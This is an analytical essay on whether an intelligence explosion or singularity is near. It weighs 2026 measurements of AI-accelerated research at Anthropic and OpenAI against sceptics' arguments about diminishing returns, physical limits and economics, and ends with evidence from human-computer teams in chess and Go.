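Now suppose that machines do all the research, and that a machine twice as capable does twice as much of it in a month.

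With a return of 2, capability doubles when the total grows by 41 per cent. The next doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, but the machines are working at twice the speed, so it takes 71 per cent as long. With a return of 0.5, the total has to quadruple for capability to double. Each doubling then takes four times as much work as the one before, so even at twice the speed it takes twice as long.

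If the first doubling takes a year in each case, the later ones take:

| Doubling of capability | Return of 2 | Return of 1 | Return of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 192 months |
| All five | 2.8 years | 5 years | 31 years |

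No people work on any of these five doublings, yet progress accelerates in only one column. The argument for a turning point therefore combines two events that could happen at different times, or one without the other. People could stop doing the research while progress fades, as in the right-hand column, or each advance could speed up the next while people still do part of the research.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a "recursive reproduction number" and uses it to define the second event without mentioning people. The number is similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections, and it compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. As an invented example, suppose a discovery adds 10 points to a model's score. If the number is 0.8, the discovery adds 8 more points in the next development cycle, then 6.4, and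 the total never passes 50. If the number is 1.2, it adds 12, then 14.4, and the total grows without limit as long as the number stays above 1.

That paper also shows why the change could be hard to see. A system can pass the threshold before any acceleration is visible, since the first few cycles at 1.2 look much like cycles at 1. Rapid progress can also occur below the threshold, for example because a laboratory has become more productive for other reasons. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a chart of progress alone whether a system has passed the threshold, and would have to measure the feedback itself.

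### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of mostly academic economists, attempted this in 2026. They asked whether AI has reached "self-sustaining acceleration", in which capabilities grow faster and faster without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time, which is stricter than Good's usage. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

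return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

"Efficiency" is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when engineers need half as much computing power to train a model to the same standard.

They estimate the return to research by comparing two growth rates. Efficiency and the inputs to research have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. They measure the third quantity with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. This quantity is about 6.5, the number of points added to the index when efficiency is multiplied by about 2.7.

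Nobody has measured the second quantity well, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The result is one divided by 6.5, or about 15 per cent more research effort for each extra point of capability. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

They then estimate the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so even this generous estimate is below 15 per cent.

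That conclusion depends on disputed inputs. One estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues has efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. In the same formula, that would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would exceed it. Other evidence suggests a lower return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs now grow fivefold a year and efficiency still only triples, the return falls to about 0.7 and the threshold rises to about 23 per cent.

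Two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and write that they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and they think the figure has been rising.

Cunningham and colleagues add that an acceleration might be narrow or short. AI might become very good at the parts of research where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster, and improve much less at anything else. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI makes one free, the total cost only halves. Progress would speed up for a while, then stall until AI could also improve the other process.

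### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic has published the most direct estimate of how far AI has taken over the work of AI research from people. In September 2026 it reported an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervise these projects. Anthropic used its own models to rate the projects, so the rise could reflect a change in how the models rate them rather than a change in the projects themselves.

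As a rough estimate from Amdahl's law, research would go only 1.35 times as fast if the index measures working time and Claude did its 26 per cent share instantly but gave no help with the rest. Any larger speed-up would have to come mainly from the other 74 per cent, where people are in charge and AI assists.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. It was less certain in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in an unpublished version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said this was more likely too high than too low, but still called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

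The strongest outside evidence came in November from METR, which had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing staff and examining internal data, including test results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the benchmark result behind this, a growth rate 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

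METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. On that estimate, without AI progress would have sped up to about 1.2 times its earlier rate, rather than about twice. Staff told METR that they used the models mostly as assistants, which is consistent with the arithmetic on the 26 per cent. METR also saw signs that work done by the models entirely on their own would soon play a larger part.

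Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports other caveats. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. But the estimate would be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. METR saw no major obstacle to another twelve months of progress, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work and was not confident.

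In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure. Users of the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

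Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Salvaggio notes it was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Good's turning point may be observable in principle, but only by people who work for the companies concerned or have agreements with them.

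On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had needed to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

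OpenAI's researchers evidently find such agents useful. Willison (2026) describes a chart from the company's report that shows the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Spending does not measure research output, however. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

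Researchers outside the companies have found plenty of automation but no system that carries out the whole cycle of improvement without people. The RAND Corporation paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. It also found that no laboratory systematically reports how much of its progress comes from ideas that AI produced. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the technical literature, reached a similar view. It found that systems can change themselves and retain the useful changes, and that in limited settings they can get better at making such changes, but that existing studies do not show reliably accelerating self-improvement.

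A paper that 22 researchers published on 28 September 2026 reports, according to the magazine *Exame*, that by some tentative extrapolations AI will automate research projects of several months by mid-2028.

### Claims that takeoff has begun

Some industry leaders say the process is already under way. Klainerman quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

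Whether Amodei is right depends on what "recursive self-improvement" means, and the METR note lists three usages. Some people apply the term whenever a model's abilities help make better models. Others require this feedback to be strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies it to a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Amodei's statement is true in the first sense, and METR's report is good evidence for it at one company. The published evidence doesn't support it in the second sense, because a rate that has doubled once might stay at its new level, or in the third, because people still run the research.

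Altman's claim is harder to defend as a description of the time when he made it. The acceleration that METR measured dates from October 2025, four months later, and concerns a different company. In mid-2025 an influential trial, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. Altman might reply that a takeoff starts before anyone can measure it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that this is possible, but then he could not have known from the pace of progress that a takeoff had started.

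Klainerman thinks people who make such claims confuse parts with a whole. He accepts that systems can now improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own coding software and tests the result, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. But he compares this with attempts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists have made many components of a cell but still cannot make a cell that sustains itself. He also doubts that systems trained to meet goals set by people could invent something like calculus, since nobody could have written down that goal in advance.

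The comparison with chemistry is a useful warning, but it understates what has happened in AI research. A half-automated laboratory already seems to produce better models faster, whereas a half-assembled cell does nothing. His point about invention would matter most if further progress depended on new concepts. If ordinary improvements to existing methods are enough, machines could make a lot of progress without inventing anything comparable to calculus.

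Whether Anthropic has passed its own warning thresholds is also disputed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that, from her reading of the November report, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy "has already been crossed".

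ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply to METR's findings by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who wrote that many of the conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research and that the pace could increase further. By his account, METR had also concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

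## The argument that progress will slow before any singularity

Some sceptics accept that progress in computing helps produce further progress, but expect it to slow before it transforms human life. Some argue that the remaining problems are harder, others that every growth curve eventually levels off, and others that most of the economy gains little from faster computers. Several of them still expect very capable machines one day, and so disagree with Kurzweil only about speed or timing.

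### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They allowed that a singularity might happen one day but expected it to be "a very long time coming", in a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reconstructs their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that engineers could get the software in three ways: by understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch.

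Allen and Greaves thought a "complexity brake" would slow the first route. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that understanding the brain "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study reveals more variation between neurons. Each advance then requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Kurzweil's timetable depended on brain science speeding up enormously, and they expected the brake to work against this.

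They did not think duplication would avoid the problem. In a comparison quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they noted that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight. On building intelligence from scratch, they considered AI programs brittle because the programs failed outside the narrow tasks they were designed for.

A week later, in *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read his book and had cited only an essay from 2001. His main argument was that there is less to understand about the brain than Allen and Greaves supposed. The genome holds the instructions for growing a brain, and Kurzweil calculated that it compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concerns the brain. This is far too little to specify every connection separately, so most of the brain's structure must come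 from repeated patterns and from learning.

This is a good answer to the claim that every circuit needs its own theory. But a short set of instructions can still be very hard to understand, and these work only inside a growing embryo.

In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) replied more simply that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand.

Engineers later succeeded by the third route, with language models whose workings they still understand only partly. Brain science could therefore be as slow as Allen and Greaves said without delaying AI. This also weakens Kurzweil's reply, even though capable software did arrive, because he was defending the speed of a science that AI turned out not to need. Cannon was right that engineers did not need understanding first, although scanning played no part in their success.

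The complexity brake still stands as a more general claim that problems in any field get harder as the field advances. If this is true of AI research, the brake could slow progress there too.

### S-shaped curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a forecaster, argued against Kurzweil's exponential curve in "The Singularity Myth" (2006) on the grounds that nothing in nature keeps growing exponentially. Populations and the sales of new products tend to follow an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. What looks like exponential growth is only the lower part of that curve. Kurzweil had taken his lists of historical milestones from Modis's collection. Modis thought the same data showed an S-curve near its steepest point, which would mean that change was about to slow.

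The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic. If N is the growing quantity, L its ceiling and r its early growth rate, then:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/L)

The bracket is the only difference from exponential growth. When N is 1 per cent of L, the bracket equals 0.99, so the growth rate is only 1 per cent below the exponential rate.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the exponential | Time since 1 per cent, in early doubling times |
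|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 6.6 |
| 90% | 10% | 9.8 |
| 99% | 1% | 13.3 |

Kurzweil's recent figure for computing power per dollar is a doubling every sixteen months, or 68.2 per cent growth a year if the curve is exponential. On a logistic curve with the same underlying rate, growth at 1 per cent of the ceiling would be 67.3 per cent a year. Nobody measures the price of computing accurately enough to detect that difference. Yet on the logistic curve, computing power per dollar would reach half its ceiling in less than nine years, and its growth rate would have fallen by half.

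Even a perfect exponential fit to past data is weak evidence that growth will continue for another two decades. But the same data cannot show that a ceiling is near, because the early part of a growth curve looks the same whether the ceiling is a hundred or a million times the current level. Sceptics therefore need other evidence to locate the ceiling.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but thinks that the succession of technologies, from relays to integrated circuits and beyond, produces continued exponential growth. The history of processor speed gives him some support. John Mashey, commenting on a 2012 blog post, pointed out that Intel's chips had reached about 3 gigahertz by around 2002. If speeds had kept doubling every two years, chips would have reached 90 to 100 gigahertz ten years later. Instead, speeds stalled, and manufacturers put several processors on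 each chip. Total computing power kept growing, but only programs that can divide their work among processors benefit.

Neither curve can show whether another technology will be ready next time, because that depends on engineering. If the ceiling is low, Modis's objection calls into question whether a singularity will happen at all, but growth would still look exponential in 2045 if the ceiling is as high as Kurzweil's estimate of what a kilogram of matter could compute.

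### Whether intelligence can run away

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, gave six arguments against runaway growth in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He defines the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially.

| Walsh's name for the argument | Claim | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|
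| Fast-thinking dog | A dog that thought faster still could not play chess, so speed alone does not bring intelligence | When |
| Anthropocentric | Human intelligence is one part of a wide range, and there is no reason to expect a runaway to begin there | When |
| Meta-intelligence | Doing a task well is different from being able to improve how one learns it | Whether and when |
| Diminishing returns | Each improvement may be smaller than the last, so the total may stay bounded | Whether |
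| Limits of intelligence | Intelligence may have a ceiling, just as speed does | Whether |
| Computational complexity | Some problems grow faster than any computer improves, and some have no general solution | Whether |

Walsh still expected superhuman machines. He predicted them in 30 or 40 years, which means between 2046 and 2056, but thought people might have to "painfully" program much of the machines' intelligence themselves. His forecast for when machines will surpass people is close to 2045, even though his paper's title seems to reject Kurzweil's forecast.

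The meta-intelligence argument has held up least well. In 2016 Walsh wrote that deep learning had not improved itself and that every advance in its algorithms had come from human effort. AlphaEvolve and the acceleration at Anthropic have since made that description out of date. The distinction between intelligence and meta-intelligence remains valid because people still direct such research, but it no longer shows that machines cannot help improve how they learn.

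Naam offered a modern counterpart to the dog argument in October 2026. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* argues that running many AI agents in parallel solves more problems sooner but adds little ability to solve harder ones, though Naam admits that experimental data are scarce. The best reply is that speed matters more once a mind is capable of the task. A faster researcher can do more research, even though a faster dog still can't play chess. Greater scale has also given language models new abilities, not just faster answers.

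Human intelligence could still be a tipping point because people do the research that machines would have to take over. Walsh replies that people may not be intelligent enough to build a machine that starts runaway growth in intelligence. He concedes that a tipping point might exist at some other level, but then the date of human-level AI would not be the date of the tipping point.

The last two arguments are harder to overturn, but they may not matter much in practice. Walsh sees no reason to think either that human intelligence is near the limit or that the limit is far above it. Recent results suggest there is at least some room above human ability in mathematics. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, from July 2026, reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, which had been open for 87 years.

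To see how complexity could limit progress, suppose that solving a problem with n parts takes 2^n steps. Each doubling of computing power then allows only one more part, so Kurzweil's billionfold increase would raise the largest solvable problem from, say, 50 parts to 80. People face the same limit with far less computing power, so machines can overtake them while still being subject to it, but the machines' ability to solve such problems would not grow explosively.

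### Whether good ideas become harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in more detail that self-improvement would meet diminishing returns in "Against the singularity hypothesis", published in *Philosophical Studies*. He considers the claim that machines will become many times more intelligent than the most intelligent human within years or months. According to Harris's summary of the paper, Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs stronger evidence than anyone has given.

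His best-known evidence comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who found that the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose about eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. New Things Under the Sun's *Innovation (mostly) Gets Harder* explains that they measured effort by dividing yearly spending on semiconductor research by researchers' wages, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Transistor counts grew by a steady 35 per cent a year, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971. For corn and soybeans, research effort rose between six-fold and more than twenty-fold, depending on the measure, but yields grew no faster. For cotton and wheat, constant effort sustained constant growth for long periods.

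This evidence counts less against an intelligence explosion than it first seems to. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. An eighteen-fold rise in effort is about four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of transistor counts. By the rough test in the previous section, a return of five would produce acceleration if a machine with twice as many transistors could do twice as much research.

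Thorstad has a separate argument against that assumption. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but computers plainly did not become 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Whether gains look linear or exponential depends partly on the scale used to measure them, as with chess ratings. But if doubling the hardware makes a machine only slightly better at research, progress can slow even if ideas become only a little harder to find.

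Thorstad also questions Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that the ability to design intelligent systems increases in proportion to intelligence. Chalmers supported it by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with ordinary people, who design nothing comparable. Thorstad answers that this comparison shows only that the thesis holds at one level of intelligence, whereas an intelligence explosion requires it to hold at every level the machines pass through.

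In the comments on the summary, one reader objected that standard models of economic growth predict accelerating growth even if ideas become harder to find. The models assume that AI can do most useful tasks and that people can turn economic output into more AI workers. A larger economy then pays for more researchers, who enlarge the economy further. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted by Econlib, similarly argues that innovators use up the easy ideas, but a growing economy can explore more of the difficult ones. A defender of Thorstad replied that the paper presents diminishing returns as a reason for doubt, not a decisive obstacle.

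The outcome also depends on whether researchers can work around bottlenecks. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which growth accelerates rapidly if machines take over all of invention but stays steady if some important part still needs people. Another commenter on the Thorstad summary thought such limits were less rigid in AI, because developers who run short of data can write algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. This helps when one input can replace another, but developers would still have to wait for factories to be built.

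New estimates for AI research appeared in 2026. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculated that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures of 9 and 15 per cent imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Both estimates put the feedback below the threshold, but the smaller gap could close quickly. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each further unit takes more resources. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

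Noahpinion also quotes a reply from the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which current models excel, where persistence uncovers many easy results that people have overlooked. If so, machines might find many such results even in a field whose best ideas are getting scarcer, and progress could be fast for several years before diminishing returns set in.

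Naam supported his argument by saying that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, but METR's later findings at Anthropic made that point partly out of date. His claim about diminishing returns still stands, because progress can speed up for a time even as each step takes more resources.

Thorstad's arguments are about whether machine intelligence will rise abruptly. Machines could still reach the same level gradually over twenty years, which would meet Kurzweil's date without contradicting Thorstad.

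### Slow progress outside computing

The Australian economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's book on the blog Crooked Timber in *Singularity draft review* (2005), and doubted that faster computers would transform everything else. He has since republished the review several times, including in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away".

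Quiggin thought that people who work with computers mistake the pace of their own field for the pace of technology in general. The book he was reviewing took six weeks to reach him from the United States, as it would have in his great-grandfather's day, although anyone could download many other books in minutes. Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and in many cases travelled more slowly. In the *Singularity review repost* (2012), he added that a haircut takes as long as it did a century ago.

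Quiggin took Moore's law seriously, however. A two-year doubling time makes computing about a thousand times cheaper in twenty years, and he saw two possible results. Computers might do mostly the same things as before at almost no cost, in which case they would gradually stop contributing to economic growth. Or digital methods might spread through industry after industry, each of which would then improve as fast as computing. For example, he estimated that the rate of technical progress in communications jumped around 1990 from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent.

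Whether total spending on computing rises or falls as its price drops depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which people buy more computing when its price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is E and the price falls to a thousandth of its original level, total spending is multiplied by approximately 1000^(E − 1).

| Elasticity | Computing bought | Total spending on computing |
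|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times | 0.03 times |
| 0.9 | 501 times | 0.5 times |
| 1.0 | 1,000 times | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 1,995 times | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 31,623 times | 32 times |

An earlier Crooked Timber post, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), takes its name from the middle row. Computing's share of the economy stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to 1. But the share changes slowly when the elasticity is a little above 1. At 1.1, spending on computing takes twenty years to double, and a growing economy would absorb part of that increase.

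Quiggin estimated that the real elasticity was slightly above 1. The economist JW Mason objected in the comments that official statistics may produce that result automatically. Suppose people buy a million computers at $1,000 each one year and again the next, and statisticians judge the second year's machines to be 10 per cent better. The statistics then show a price about 10 per cent lower and a quantity 10 per cent higher, which implies an elasticity of about 1 even though spending has not changed. Mason noted that between 2001 and 2011 the US stock of computers grew by 133 per cent in quality-adjusted terms but only 3 per cent in current dollars.

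Quiggin also explained why cheap computing need not raise output in proportion. In weather forecasting, steady improvements in accuracy require exponentially more computation. If most problems eventually follow this pattern, a thousandfold fall in the price of computing would improve results only modestly. He was not convinced that the singularity was near, but he did not rule out very rapid growth and thought that even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

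The AI of 2026 fits parts of Quiggin's argument well. Noahpinion considers the best models more intelligent than people in many ways, but finds that daily life has changed little, productivity growth is good but not amazing, and long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did ten years earlier. In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, deBoer compares recent progress with that of earlier decades. American infant mortality fell from about 100 deaths per 1,000 births in 1900 to about 20 in 1970, and is now a little under 6, so most of the improvement came before the digital age. But the rate has so little room left to fall that it would improve slowly whatever computers could do.

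These observations are evidence that an economic transformation has not happened yet. They are weaker evidence about 2045, because businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology. A comparison to fusion power, which has long been predicted to be twenty years away, is also hard to apply to machines that already solve problems mathematicians could not.

### Power, chips and money

Physical limits matter most for Kurzweil's figure of a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Walsh cites Koomey's law, the observation that computations per joule of energy have doubled every 19 months since the 1950s. A leading AI chip now performs at most about 10^13 simple operations per joule. Twelve more doublings by 2045 would bring this to about 4 × 10^16. On these rough and generous assumptions, the hardware in Kurzweil's calculation would then need the following power.

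| Capacity, as a multiple of all human brains | Power needed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 gigawatts | about two large nuclear reactors |
| 1,000 | 2.4 terawatts | about two-thirds of the world's present electricity |
| 1,000,000 | 2,400 terawatts | over 100 times the world's present energy use |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2.4 million terawatts | about 14 times the sunlight reaching the Earth |

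A year's production of hardware with a billion times the capacity of all human brains could therefore not run on Earth unless efficiency improved far faster than Koomey's law predicts. Kurzweil expects new designs to compute with very little heat, which physics allows in principle, but engineers have not built useful computers of that kind. By 2045, matching the capacity of all human brains would take little power, and even a thousand times that capacity might be feasible. The energy limit is thus a strong objection to Kurzweil's threshold for 2045, but it does little to rule out machines that surpass people.

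The size of atoms also limits how far transistors can shrink. In 2005 Quiggin noted that on existing trends transistors would be smaller than atoms within about fifteen years, and that the industry had plans for only two or three more generations. He also reported Gordon Moore's reply that the industry had never planned further ahead than that. The warning was premature, since computing continued to improve, but the physical limit remains. Further gains depend increasingly on better designs, stacked chips and larger numbers of chips, and building more chips takes factories and money.

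Money may be the nearest limit on progress. If spending on computing started at $1 trillion a year and doubled annually, it would exceed the world's current annual economic output in less than seven years. Progress that depends on doubling budgets each year must therefore slow within a decade, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

Investors may stop funding data centres sooner. When Quiggin republished his review again in November 2026, he asked in *The singularity and the knife-edge* whether demand for AI would grow fast enough to bring in the revenue that data-centre owners expect. He expected that if AI transformed only a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, most of the money would be lost and construction would come to "a shuddering halt". He found this slightly more plausible than AI taking over the economy, but thought nobody could be sure.

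Such a collapse would not necessarily delay Kurzweil's date by much, since a tenfold change in spending moves it by a little over four years at the sixteen-month rate. The delay would be longer if the collapse also cut the budgets for making computing cheaper.

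## Do people using computers keep up with computers alone?

Slower progress would delay the moment when machines overtake people, but it would not show whether that moment can exist. The feedback-loop argument depends on people gaining enough from computers to keep up with them. Researchers can test this by giving the same task to a person, a computer, and a person using a computer. As long as the pair does better than the computer alone, computers have not overtaken people in that field, but they have once the person adds nothing. A computer may outperform an unaided person long before it outperforms a person using a computer, so the date when computers overtake people in a field can depend on which comparison is used.

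A person can always accept the computer's answer, but people sometimes overrule it, and the result depends on how well they choose when to do so:

accuracy of the pair = m + f × (h − c)

When a person can overrule a computer, the pair's accuracy is m + f(h − c), where m is the computer's accuracy over all cases, f is the share of cases in which the person overrules it, and h and c are the shares of those overruled cases in which the person is right and the computer would have been right. Suppose the computer is right 95 per cent of the time and the person overrules it in one case in ten. If the person is right in 80 per cent of those cases and the computer in 50 per cent, the pair's accuracy rises to 98 per cent. If those two figures are swapped, it falls to 92 per cent.

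If a computer working alone is right a fraction m of the time, a human partner can raise its accuracy by at most 1 − m. When the computer is right 99.9 per cent of the time, even a perfect partner can add only a tenth of a percentage point, and a careless one can lower accuracy by far more.

### Chess

Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, proposed "advanced chess" a year later, in which each player consults a computer during the game. He drew the first match 3–3 against Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. The computers seem to have cancelled much of his advantage, though two short matches are weak evidence. Neither match tested a person using a computer against a computer playing alone.

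People using computers kept up with computers alone in a 2005 chess tournament. Its "freestyle" rules let anyone team up with other players or computers, according to a passage by Kasparov reproduced in Hear Ye!'s blog post *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). About 50 teams entered the qualifier. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. Only one was a machine without human help, and a grandmaster using a weaker machine outclassed it. Two versions of Hydra, a chess computer with far more powerful hardware than its rivals, failed to reach the quarter-finals, though in the same month Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the ten best players in the world, by five and a half points to a half.

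ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament using three ordinary computers. Their ratings were more than 1,000 points below those of some grandmasters in the event. In the final they beat a grandmaster and his strong partner by 2.5 to 1.5.

They explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, analysed different lines separately, and then compared the evaluations of several chess programs. They knew which kinds of position each program evaluated poorly, and they tried to look further ahead than it searched. Stephen had also tested one of their openings in hundreds of games. At move 23 of the decisive game, they rejected the move that almost every program preferred. They thought their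 opponent's only sensible plan was to advance his central pawns, so they chose a move that would force him to move his queen first.

Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat both a powerful machine alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process. *The Rise and Fall* says this is sometimes called "Kasparov's Law" and counts it among the most cited ideas about working with AI. Kasparov's conclusion rests on few games, since one win and three draws decided the final. It also depended on the programs of 2005. Software can compare the evaluations of several programs without a person, and programs have since become much better at the long-term judgement that the amateurs supplied.

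Human help still seemed useful in 2014. Thirty players from freestyle, pure computer and correspondence chess competed in what Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, called arguably the strongest computer chess tournament ever. Anson Williams and his team of helpers won (Nickel, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*). But they finished only one point ahead after 29 rounds, and entrants chose their own hardware, so a better computer could explain their lead. In a comparable event in 2017, a program entered without a human partner reportedly came first.

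Correspondence chess players may also use programs and have days to consider each move, which should give human judgement its best chance to affect the result. Yet nearly every game in recent world championship finals has ended in a draw. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, a page promoting a database of such games, describes opening research as joint work by players and programs. It may be, but if both sides can now reliably avoid losing, the human contribution rarely changes a result. Most experts think perfect chess is a draw, so a human partner can add little to a program that already plays well enough not to lose.

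Chess players without computers are much further behind. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that a program beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, by 14 points to 2 in fast games, even though it started every game without one of its knights.

In chess, computers therefore overtook people twice. They passed the best unaided players between 1997 and 2005, and on their own they passed players who use computers some time after 2005, probably by the late 2010s. Nobody can say in which year the second happened, partly because the human contribution shrank gradually and partly because organisers held few large tournaments that could have measured it.

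### Go

AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the leading Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. In a 2023 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with the one a superhuman program would have chosen. Human decisions became significantly better after such programs appeared, and moves that nobody had played before became both more common and more successful.

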